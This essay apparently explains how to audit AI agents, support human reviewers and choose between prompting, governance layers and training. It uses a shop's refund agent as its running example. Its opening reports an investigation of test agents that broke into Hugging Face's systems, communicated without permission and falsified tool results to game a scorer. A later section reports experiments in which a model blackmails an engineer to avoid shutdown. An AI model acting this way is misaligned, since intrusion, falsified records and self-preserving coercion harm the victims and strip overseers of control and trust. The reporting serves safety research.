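In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is an unusually detailed audit based on records. Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

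| Question | Evidence | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | Messages and transcripts | Roughly 1,200 communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Was the record complete? | 100 random messages, each traced to the action that wrote it | It covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Had agents falsified the record? | A search for false tool results | At least 96 transcripts contained some, and the search may have missed others |
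| Why did they join the attack? | The agents' stated reasoning | Most often to learn how the test's scoring worked, if the reasoning was faithful |
| Why did many agents stop at the same time? | None | Unknown |

The false tool results are a warning to designers of audit trails, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR might have missed more careful falsification. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. One wrote right after a test that the false output had worked, so in that case the reasoning was better evidence than the log of actions.

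The evidence on motives is weaker because it depends on what the agents wrote. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. Many traces giving the same reason would be stronger evidence than one if they were independent, but the agents were mostly copies of the same model and read one another's messages.

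The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages. One early draft missed a large amount of data, and in another case the model described nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, although they found no specific case of this.

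OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and supplied the data, though it gave the investigators more when they asked. It also limited the published report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased others, so readers have less evidence than the investigators had. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how far the attackers got. Even a thorough account of the agents' reasoning can't answer those questions.

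### A procedure for the auditor

An auditor who has to assess entry 1042 can work from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

1. **Start with events that the agent couldn't alter.** The payment company's statement establishes whether 480 dollars left the account. A log that the agent can edit doesn't qualify, even if it looks like a list of events.
2. **Recompute whatever a program can recompute.** The auditor can work out the order's age from its date, compare the amount with the price, and run rule set 31 again to see whether it gives the same verdict.
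3. **Rerun the case with one assumption changed.** The auditor might replace the photo with one of an undamaged screen and keep everything else the same, in a copy of the system that can't make payments.
4. **Treat everything else as the model's testimony.** This includes the stated reason, any claim to have checked something, and any confidence score without a track record.

The second step can take a long time if the trace is long. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose dividing a trace into small linked steps and sending each to a program, a language model or a person, depending on what the step requires. Each auditor sees only some of the steps, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal the whole trace to anyone. The researchers calculate that the system would tolerate up to 30% dishonest auditors, but they assume that auditors make mistakes independently. Even if every step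 is correct, the model may have reached its answer another way.

The third step needs more than one run, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the agent recommends a refund in 80% of runs with the original photo. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, the auditor needs about 80 runs of each version. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290 runs of each. Running this many may be too much work for every complaint, but the shop could do it for large disputed refunds and for a fixed set of test cases whenever the model changes.

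A rerun shows how the system tends to behave but can't establish what happened in October. If refunds fall sharply when the screen is intact, the crack usually matters, but the original recommendation could still have been an exception. If they don't fall, the photo may still have been one of two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Bürger and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments and draw conclusions only about sets of traces.

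Recorded reasoning is most useful when it points to a problem. If the model wrote that the label in the photo didn't match the order, the auditor should compare the two, whether or not the mismatch affected the decision. The auditor still has to look at the photo when the model wrote that everything matched.

The rerun also depends on the vendor still offering the same model. If the vendor has withdrawn refund-model-2026-08, the auditor can complete the first two steps but has to leave "because the screen is visibly cracked" in the record as an unverified claim.

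## Helping the person who makes the final decision

An auditor can spend an afternoon on a disputed refund, but the reviewer who approves it may have only a minute, so they rely mostly on what the layer shows them. If they approve every recommendation without looking at the photo, the agent is making the decisions that the shop pays a person to make.

### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Alert fatigue sets in when a person sees so many warnings, most of them false, that they stop reading them. The audit trail can give early signs of all three:

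| Problem | Approvals | Overrides | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Match the agent's recommendations almost exactly | Rare, even when the agent is wrong | Short, and the same for easy and hard cases |
| Under-reliance | Fall short of what the policy allows | Frequent, and later checks side with the agent | Long, because the reviewer redoes the work |
| Alert fatigue | Cover nearly every flagged payment | Reviewers dismiss almost every warning | Shrinks as the number of warnings grows |

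None of these signs is proof. Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those five, and another overrides five of the right ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes ten. The shop therefore needs separate override rates for right and wrong recommendations, which it can calculate only for cases where it knows whether the recommendation was right.

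Alert fatigue can be a reasonable response to a bad detector. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds are bad, and a detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so a reviewer who dismisses every alarm without reading it is right 84% of the time. If the detector flagged only 1% of the good refunds, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and most of its alarms would be true. That improvement would probably help more than telling reviewers to concentrate.

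### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to advice from an AI system. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

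Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, some with a note when the AI was uncertain. The rest had one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
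| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people who had never seen the wrong suggestions still did much better on the meals where those suggestions appeared. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though not more difficult. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't establish whether deciding before seeing a suggestion is better than waiting for one.

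Accuracy over all meals barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, forcing gains 19 points on those and loses 5 on the rest, so it pays when:

**19w > 5(1 − w), or w > 21%**

This is a rough figure, because Buçinca and colleagues did not report the five-point loss directly and it could be due to chance. The principle probably applies to the shop. Asking for a reviewer's own judgement on every refund would lower accuracy if the agent is nearly always right. It makes more sense for the cases the layer has held, where a larger share of the recommendations is likely to be wrong.

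Forcing also helped participants who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped the others. When the AI was wrong, their rate of choosing both the correct ingredient to replace and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. The others' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

### Asking about assumptions

The meals required one short decision each, whereas language models often produce long drafts and plans. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. Participants judged whether the work was ready, went through one of four conditions, and then judged it again:

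- An assumptions prompt had them pick a step of the plan and say what the AI must have assumed, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- A what-if prompt had them name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts.
- The control group clicked "Proceed".

People with the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the what-if group was the only one they significantly outperformed. Their advantage over people with no prompt was not significant. Overall workload was similar in all four groups. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly improve accuracy, so reviewers' preference alone isn't a good enough reason to choose an interface.

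The paper's statistical model contradicts its main result. It puts the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt at 0.45 times those with no prompt, which would mean the prompt makes feedback less accurate. It also gives higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results show lower accuracy. The analysis may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, which would explain both contradictions. Until someone settles this, the study is weak evidence that the prompt helps.

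Interviews with 12 other people suggest how it might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The prompt sent them back to a step of the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. Similarly, a refund reviewer could notice that nobody has established which product is in the photo.

Ghosh and colleagues did not test a plain list of assumptions. A reviewer can scroll past such a list as easily as any other text, so it seems better to turn its most important unresolved item into a question.

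### What explanations and disagreement add

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose after the prediction and levelled off after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. The study was small, and a third look at the same puzzle might have raised confidence anyway.

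Displayed reasoning can also lead reviewers to neglect what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment on hiring decisions, where people saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning from an AI. The no-reasoning and brief-reasoning groups waited equally long, so waiting time can't explain the difference between them. In the shop, a reviewer might know that a courier damaged a batch of parcels last week, while the agent has no record of it. A persuasive paragraph about the photo could distract the reviewer from that information.

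Shorter reasoning is easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations were rated easier to understand than DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, and traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct were rated easiest of all. These ratings don't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

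Less evidence is available on showing people disagreement, such as two models' opposing arguments side by side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this set-up with GPT-3.5, a much older model. People guessed the answer to a two-choice question and stated their confidence, and some then read an argument for each side. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it is a risk whenever people must enter a judgement before seeing the arguments. A reviewer who has just typed "defective" may skim the argument against it.

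A specific disagreement is probably more useful to the reviewer than two general arguments. A reviewer who sees "The order number is 5518, but one model reads 5581 on the label" can check the photo instead of having to decide which argument sounds better.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A human reviewer may still be worth having if the person and the agent together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

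Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, with AI agents finding the studies and extracting the data. Both sets of differences are in standard deviations:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (1,955 results from 420 papers) |
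| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence of a general pattern. It doesn't predict the result in a particular workplace, because results varied enormously between experiments. The second comparison is also demanding. Researchers use the same noisy scores to decide whether the person or the AI is better and to compare that winner with the pair, which overstates the winner's performance when the person and the AI are close. Only 30 papers were checked at each stage of the automated review.

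The newer analysis also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. This seems to conflict with the puzzle and hiring experiments, but systems that give explanations may differ in other ways from those that don't, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Explanations could also raise average performance by leading people to follow an AI that is usually right, while making them worse at spotting its mistakes.

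In both comparisons, results were better when the work was divided, though this finding is also exploratory. In the refund case, software can calculate the order's age, an employee can judge the photo, and a manager can decide which rule prevails. Having the manager repeat all three tasks would take longer and give them more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The Architect's Pen

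Some designers want the person to reflect throughout the conversation with the model, not just at the final decision. In *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call their version "The Architect's Pen", after the way architects think by drawing. The person first sets out the problem and what matters in it. The model turns this into text, and the person looks for unsupported claims, considers what would prove them wrong and revises the request. These steps repeat as often as necessary, and the software records each round.

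A companion paper, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, turns the reflection into five prompts for high-stakes work:

1. Are you under stress or time pressure?
2. What evidence would prove this interpretation wrong?
3. Would your judgement change after 15 minutes, or tomorrow?
4. Would you stand by this reasoning if a colleague reviewed it?
5. What outcome do you expect, and what happened 30 days later?

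The system would show only light cues in everyday use and optional cues in creative work. It would also treat rapid clicking through the prompts as a sign of shallow review.

Both papers are proposals and contain no experimental data. The first lists six hypotheses, including that people will accept fewer plausible but false answers and that their confidence will match their accuracy more closely. To test them, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest having the same people alternate between an ordinary chat and the new interface, on tasks whose answers experts can verify.

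The proposed score combines accuracy with the number of reflective turns and the share of self-corrections, and it is expected to rise as people reflect more. Because the number of turns is part of the score, the score could rise even if nobody made a better decision. A fair test would report accuracy separately, along with the time people spent.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that prompts add mental effort, that people may give empty answers to get past them, and that a company could use the record to simulate oversight. They also accept that deliberate friction suits customer service poorly because customers expect a fast reply. Five questions and a 15-minute wait would be excessive for a 20-dollar refund, but the second question could still be useful for the 480-dollar one, since it might lead the reviewer to check the order number on the label.

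### The refund reviewer's screen

In entry 1042, nobody checked that the photo showed the product from that order. A better screen would put this question to the employee before showing any recommendation:

1. The screen shows the photo beside the shop's own picture of the product, with the order number, the price and the customer's message. It labels the defect as the customer's claim.
2. It asks two questions: "Does the photo show a defect?" and "Is this the product from order 5518?" The answers are "yes", "no" and "can't tell", with none selected in advance.
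3. It records the answers, then reveals the agent's recommendation, any fact still unconfirmed and any specific disagreement between models. The full reasoning stays behind a link.
4. The employee can keep or change the answers. A change needs a one-line reason.
5. If either answer is "can't tell", the agent asks the customer for a better photo. If both are "yes", the manager gets the case with a single question, which is whether a proven defect outweighs the 30-day limit.

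*Graphionale* (2026) uses a similar order in an experiment. Its participants answer a question, read the AI's rationale without a recommended answer, and then revise their own. The paper cites earlier findings that people think more analytically when they see no recommendation. The shop could likewise hold back the word "refund" until the employee has looked at the evidence.

The questions should cover only what needs a person's judgement, not facts such as the order's age. Small refunds within 30 days don't need this screen. The shop can reserve it for large payments, conflicts between rules and decisions that depend on an unconfirmed fact. If the two questions take 30 seconds per case and the layer holds 100 cases a day, staff spend 50 minutes a day answering them.

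Warnings should be equally selective. An unconfirmed product can block the "approve" button, while a spelling mistake in the customer's name can appear in a side panel. If reviewers keep dismissing a warning and later checks confirm they were right, the shop should narrow or remove it.

Recording employees' answers before and after they see the agent's recommendation also lets the shop measure reliance directly. Unlike an approval rate alone, these records can distinguish too much reliance from too little. Employees rely on the agent too much if they often change a right answer to match a wrong recommendation, and too little if they keep their wrong answers after seeing good advice.

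The shop can get cases with known answers by adding some invented refunds to the queue, with the payment tool disconnected. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) paid people for each correct judgement of an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The shop should plant far fewer errors, because reviewers who expect half the cases to be wrong will look harder than on a normal day. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asks people to identify the step that contains the error and, separately, to rate how much they would rely on the reasoning. The shop can likewise ask employees what is wrong with a refund as well as whether to pay it, since they might refuse a planted refund for the wrong reason and still miss the number on the label.

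## Choosing between a layer, a better prompt and training

Reflection steps, gates and review screens delay the cases they stop. If the refund agent reliably asked for a photo before promising money, the layer would stop fewer cases. The shop can try to get the agent to do this by writing clearer instructions in the prompt or by training the model, which changes its weights.

### How training changes behaviour

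Engineers call further training of a finished model fine-tuning. In supervised training, the shop supplies customer messages with good replies, and the training program adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. It does so by reducing this quantity:

**loss = −log P(good reply | message)**

The loss is close to zero when the model would almost certainly write the good reply, and it grows as that reply becomes less likely.

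Preference training needs two replies to each message, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the main model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model without a second model, by raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

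A model can also learn to reason about written principles before it answers. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for this, deliberative alignment, in 2024. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how the supervised part works:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policies, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
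2. The developers keep the request, the reasoning and the answer as a training example, but leave out the policies.
3. Supervised training on these examples teaches a model to reason in the same way without seeing the policies.

Reinforcement learning comes next, according to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026). The paper also cites later work that mixed refusals with mathematics problems in the training data to stop such models from refusing harmless requests.

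The trained model brings up the relevant rule by itself, so the operator doesn't have to include it in every prompt. But the rules are fixed during training. If the shop extended its limit from 30 days to 45, the model might keep applying the old one until someone retrained it.

### After deliberative alignment

Newer work at Anthropic suggests that the reasons in the training data matter more than the good behaviour itself. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an agent could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then compared several sets of training examples:

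| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same kind of answers, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

When generating the examples, the researchers added instructions to the prompt to get answers with reasons, then removed those instructions before training. Deliberative alignment does much the same with policies. For the advice examples, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

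Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misalignment in a separate set of checks. Training on the advice examples generalized better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem largely to safety training that was almost entirely chat without tools. A shop that trains its refund agent only on well-written replies could make the same mistake, so its examples should include decisions about when to call the payment tool.

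Laboratories are also trying to teach principles through ordinary documents before fine-tuning starts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about the specification the models were meant to follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. In Kutasov and colleagues' version, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

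OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. The effects of its documents tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. The laboratories used different documents and models, so both results may be right, but the method isn't yet reliable. A company that rents a finished model also can't use it.

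### What Reflect's figures say about the prompt

A shop could more realistically fine-tune a model on its own layer's output. Bell and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini. Reflect produces a draft and, when a rating is too low, a revised answer, so normal use generates training examples. The researchers used 1,664 revised answers for supervised training and 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions for DPO. Then they tested the trained models without any principles in the prompt:

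| Version of GPT-4.1-mini | Principles in the prompt? | Average score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 1.68 |
| Preference training (DPO) | No | 1.70 |
| Untrained | Yes | 4.55 |
| Supervised training | No | 4.60 |
| Untrained, with the full Reflect method | Yes | 4.65 |

All five scores concern the same 12 principles, but they may not come from the same test. The 4.55 and 4.65 are averages over 500 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, and the paper doesn't name the prompts behind the other three. The differences among the top three scores are therefore too small to rank supervised training against the alternatives. The jump from 1.68 is so large that different test prompts probably don't explain it.

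If the prompts did match, putting the principles in the prompt would account for 2.87 of Reflect's total gain of 2.97 points, or 97%. The starting score was low because the principles were unusual. A shop whose rules resemble ordinary good service would start higher, so a prompt or training could add less.

The paper also gives no violation rates for the trained models, so a model with an average of 4.60 could still break an important rule more often than Reflect does.

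Bell and colleagues don't explain why preference training achieved so little. One likely reason is that the model wrote both answers in each pair with the principles in its prompt. The pairs would then show the difference between a good answer and a slightly better one, but the untrained model ignored the principles altogether. The researchers also used a much lower learning rate for DPO, so the weights may have barely changed. The result is weak evidence about preference training in general.

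More worryingly, Bell and colleagues observed that using the trained models inside Reflect could give worse results than using the ordinary model, even though half of the supervised examples had included the principles to prevent this. They suggest that the models learned what a good answer looks like, including mentioning principles by name, and that the self-rating step then failed to flag answers that only looked good. Faults in nearly correct answers may also be harder to criticise. The researchers give no figures for the decline and did not test either explanation.

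The first explanation would also cast doubt on the score of 4.60, because GPT-4.1 judged the answers and may have given higher scores to those that name each principle. In the shop, a trained agent might learn to write "after reviewing the evidence" in every reply, even when it hadn't opened the photo.

### Training a model to use principles it gets later

The same group's next method tries to train models to apply principles without fixing which principles they apply. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using a pool of 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems, such as being friendly. In the first phase, each example used 8 to 15 principles chosen at random from the pool, so memorising one list would not help.

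In that phase, the model being trained writes a draft, and GPT-4.1 decides whether to keep or revise it, then writes any critique and revision. Supervised training on these examples teaches the smaller model the format, so that it produces the whole sequence in one response. Two-thirds of the examples contain a revision.

The second phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The default reward is:

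**reward = 0.2 × (format + draft + revision + both + rank) + 0.1 × length**

- "Format" rewards the correct structure.
- "Draft" is +1 if a judge prefers the new draft to the untrained model's answer, and −1 if it prefers the untrained model's.
- "Revision" is +1 if the revised answer beats the draft, and −0.3 if it loses.
- "Both" adds 2 when the response wins both comparisons.
- "Rank" depends on the final answer's place among the four.
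- "Length" is a penalty for responses over 512 tokens.

Without the comparison of drafts, the model could earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them. Because the penalty for a failed revision is small, the revision term alone makes revising worthwhile whenever it has more than a 23% chance of improving the draft (0.3 / 1.3), assuming no ties. This may be one reason the trained models revised over 90% of their answers.

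The researchers compared the trained models with the same models before training, first with the principles in the prompt and then with a prompted version of Reflect. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the answer that followed the principles better. The table gives the range across the five models, with ties counted as half a win:

| Test | Wins against the prompt alone | Wins against prompted Reflect |
|---|---|---|
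| New principles | 82.5% to 94.7% | 66.8% to 86.9% |
| Finance | 51.5% to 82.4% | 57.2% to 80.2% |
| Medicine | 63.0% to 90.5% | 59.9% to 86.3% |

These are strong results for principles the models had never seen. One model still improved in the second phase when its own untrained version did the judging, so distillation from a larger judge can't explain all of that phase's benefit. Another model beat a copy of itself trained with Constitutional AI in 77.1% of comparisons on new principles and 59.0% in finance. Both versions had the principles in their prompts.

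Serious violations of the new principles also fell by 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points in all five models compared with the prompt alone. In finance and medicine, the reduction was statistically clear for only two models.

The win rates against prompted Reflect deserve more caution. Human majorities also preferred the trained model, but the judge agreed with them on only 7 of 15 finance comparisons. The trained models' final answers were, on average, about twice as long as Reflect's. In cases where both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than Reflect's, two models still won about three-quarters of the time, while a third model won 45%.

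Bell and colleagues left a legal test out of their main results because they doubted the judge's verdicts on it. On a version with 12 legal principles, the judge preferred the trained Qwen model to the prompt alone in 15.8% of comparisons. Human raters favoured the method in the legal test, but they rated a different model's answers.

The trained model can also fail to answer when it has enough information. In a test of social bias, only some questions could be answered from the information given. With fairness principles in the prompt, the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 48.8% to 5.4%, because it kept replying "unknown". A refund agent with this habit would keep asking for proof after the customer had sent a good photo. The method also has no explicit way to rank principles, so it can't be relied on to settle the conflict between the 30-day limit and the duty to refund defective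 products. The researchers tested it only on written answers, not tool calls.

The trained models used fewer tokens than prompted Reflect, 2,148 per answer against 3,487, but more of them were output tokens, which vendors usually price higher. If an output token costs r times as much as an input token, the two methods cost the same when:

**724 + 1,424r = 2,682 + 805r, or r ≈ 3.2**

Above that ratio, prompted Reflect is cheaper despite its longer total.

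### When training pays for itself

Suppose the shop already uses Reflect and is considering supervised training on a fixed set of principles. Reflect used 2,975 more tokens per answer than the prompt alone. At an invented price of 2 dollars per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 0.6 cents per answer. If a training run costs 600 dollars and the trained model is equally good, then:

**break-even = 600 / (2,975 × 0.000002) ≈ 100,800 answers**

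A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day would get there in 101 days. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Case | Answers to break even | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Training replaces Reflect | 100,800 | 101 |
| The same, with 800 dollars of staff time for testing | 235,300 | 235 |
| Training replaces only a prompt, saving 400 tokens per answer | 750,000 | 750 |

Each policy change may require another training run. If the shop revises its refund rules every three months, the first case never breaks even. A higher price per token for the fine-tuned model would delay the break-even point further. If the trained model no longer needs the principles in its prompt, training would save a little more than the calculation assumes.

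Equal quality matters more than any of these costs. One extra mistaken refund of 480 dollars cancels the savings on about 80,700 answers. The shop should therefore compare wrong decisions before token use, and it can't make that comparison from Reflect's published averages.

### Choosing and combining

| | Better prompt | Governance layer | Training on fixed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Minutes, plus testing | Minutes for a simple rule, longer for new code | New examples, a training run and a full retest |
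| Access to weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless the vendor offers fine-tuning |
| Cost per answer | The tokens that state the principles | Very little for a program, several times the tokens for Reflect | Little or nothing extra |
| Inspectability | Anyone can read the instructions, but not how the model weighed them | The record can show rules, verdicts and revisions | Tests can reveal behaviour, but nobody can read the rule in the weights |
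| Unforeseen cases | The model has to interpret the principles | Rules miss them, though a critic may notice some | Good examples may carry over, and narrow ones may not |
| If the deployer switches it off | The instructions disappear | The checks disappear | The behaviour mostly remains |

The last row matters most to a company that supplies agents to other businesses. It can't stop every customer from disabling a slow check, so it has reason to train the behaviour it cares about most into the model. Training isn't permanent either, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model again. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites studies suggesting that safety training can be shallow, and that steering the start of an answer can change how safely a model behaves.

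The shop should start with the prompt, which is cheap and produced most of the gain in Reflect's tests. It should also have the payment gate from the start, however well the prompt works, because an instruction can't block a payment. A reflection step is worth adding if tests still find violations that cost more than the extra tokens. Training makes sense once the same violations keep appearing, the rules have stopped changing and the volume is high enough.

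Adding checks is reasonable even when a model is already well trained. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, for example, adds an inference-time method to models that have already learned to reason about safety. The layer's logs can supply training examples once someone has removed customers' personal details and checked a sample of the revisions for the critic's mistakes, which the model may otherwise learn.

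After training, the shop has to retest the layer with drafts that contain known faults, including drafts that sound careful and cite the right rule. Bell and colleagues' observation is also a reason to keep the old model, or one from another vendor, as the critic. They did not test this arrangement, but a critic that hasn't learned the agent's new phrases may be less likely to treat them as evidence.

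## Testing whether decisions improve

A new prompt, a governance layer and a training run can each make the refund agent's replies look better. Before paying for any of them, the shop has to find out whether it also improves the agent's decisions. The answer depends on what the test measures, and studies of governance layers measure very different things.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Example in the shop | Who or what measures it |
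|---|---|---|
| Rules followed | The agent asks for a photo before promising money | A program, or a model acting as judge |
| Answers judged acceptable | A manager would be willing to send the reply | People or models who read the reply |
| Tasks completed | The case ends in the payment or refusal that the policy requires | A comparison with a known right answer |
| Real consequences | Money lost to false claims, valid claims refused, customers who leave | Inspections, payment records and complaints, often weeks later |

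A layer can improve the first outcome without changing the last. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 customers who report a defect have a product that works. The bare model asks 600 of the 1,000 for a photo, and the model with the layer asks 990. If all 20 send a picture of someone else's broken screen and the staff accept it, the shop still pays 20 false claims. A manager who reads the replies would probably prefer the new ones, so the second outcome would improve too.

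Most of the evidence on governance layers concerns the first three outcomes. Reflect's violation rates measure whether the rules were followed, and JevAct's scores on simulated customer service measure whether tasks were completed. *Logical AI OS* measures rule-following and acceptability separately, and its layer improved rule-following much more clearly than acceptability.

### Setting up the trial

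Before anyone sees the data, the shop should write down its main outcome and the result that would count as success. For the refund agent, the outcome could be the share of cases where its final action matches the decision of two managers who have the inspection report.

Yuan set such a rule before comparing two ways to repair an answer. When Claude judged the results, patching only the failing part won 17 cases and rewriting the whole answer won 6 (p = 0.035), which met the rule. After Yuan corrected the checker, the split was 15 to 6 (p = 0.078). This no longer met the rule, so he downgraded the claim. He had no such rule for the comparison of acceptable answers. He finalized its scoring after learning which answers came from the layer, so he calls the comparison exploratory.

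The test cases must be ones that nobody used to build the layer. If the shop tries 20 versions that are all no better than the bare model, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Testing on new cases would expose most of these false improvements.

The test cases should also resemble ordinary work. In earlier reports, Yuan found almost no effect on samples of real Chinese conversations, mainly because people rarely made the kind of explicit requests the layer checks. Testing only cases that the bare model got wrong also gives that model almost no chance to win. One of Yuan's comparisons ended 18 to 0 for this reason, and he does not treat it as evidence that the layer is better.

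The shop can replay the same past refunds through every version of the agent, in a copy of its systems that can't make payments:

| Version | What the comparison with the full layer tests |
|---|---|
| Bare model | Whether the layer makes any difference |
| Bare model with a better prompt | Whether stating the rules clearly would do as well |
| Bare model with a plain second attempt | Whether any second try would do as well |
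| Bare model with equal compute, such as a vote among several answers | Whether the extra computation explains the gain |
| Full layer with one part removed | Whether that part contributes |

*Logical AI OS* tests a version of the better prompt. Its layer extracts a list of the user's requests, and Yuan added that list to the prompt without checking or repairing anything. With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 225 fully compliant answers out of 329, up from 209. The layer alone raised the number to 284, and the two together raised it to 289. A clearer prompt therefore explains little of this layer's gain, whereas it accounted for most of the improvement in Reflect's tests.

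Testing a governance layer by removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If a shop's date check and manager's review both catch late refunds, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. The shop should also test the layer with both removed.

### A paired test

Yuan's control for a plain second attempt shows how to analyse results when two versions handle the same cases. When the bare model's answer failed, the control asked it to answer again and meet all the requirements, without naming the one it had missed. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model, scored with the corrected checker:

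| Compared with the bare model | Both pass | Only the bare model passes | Only the other version passes | Both fail |
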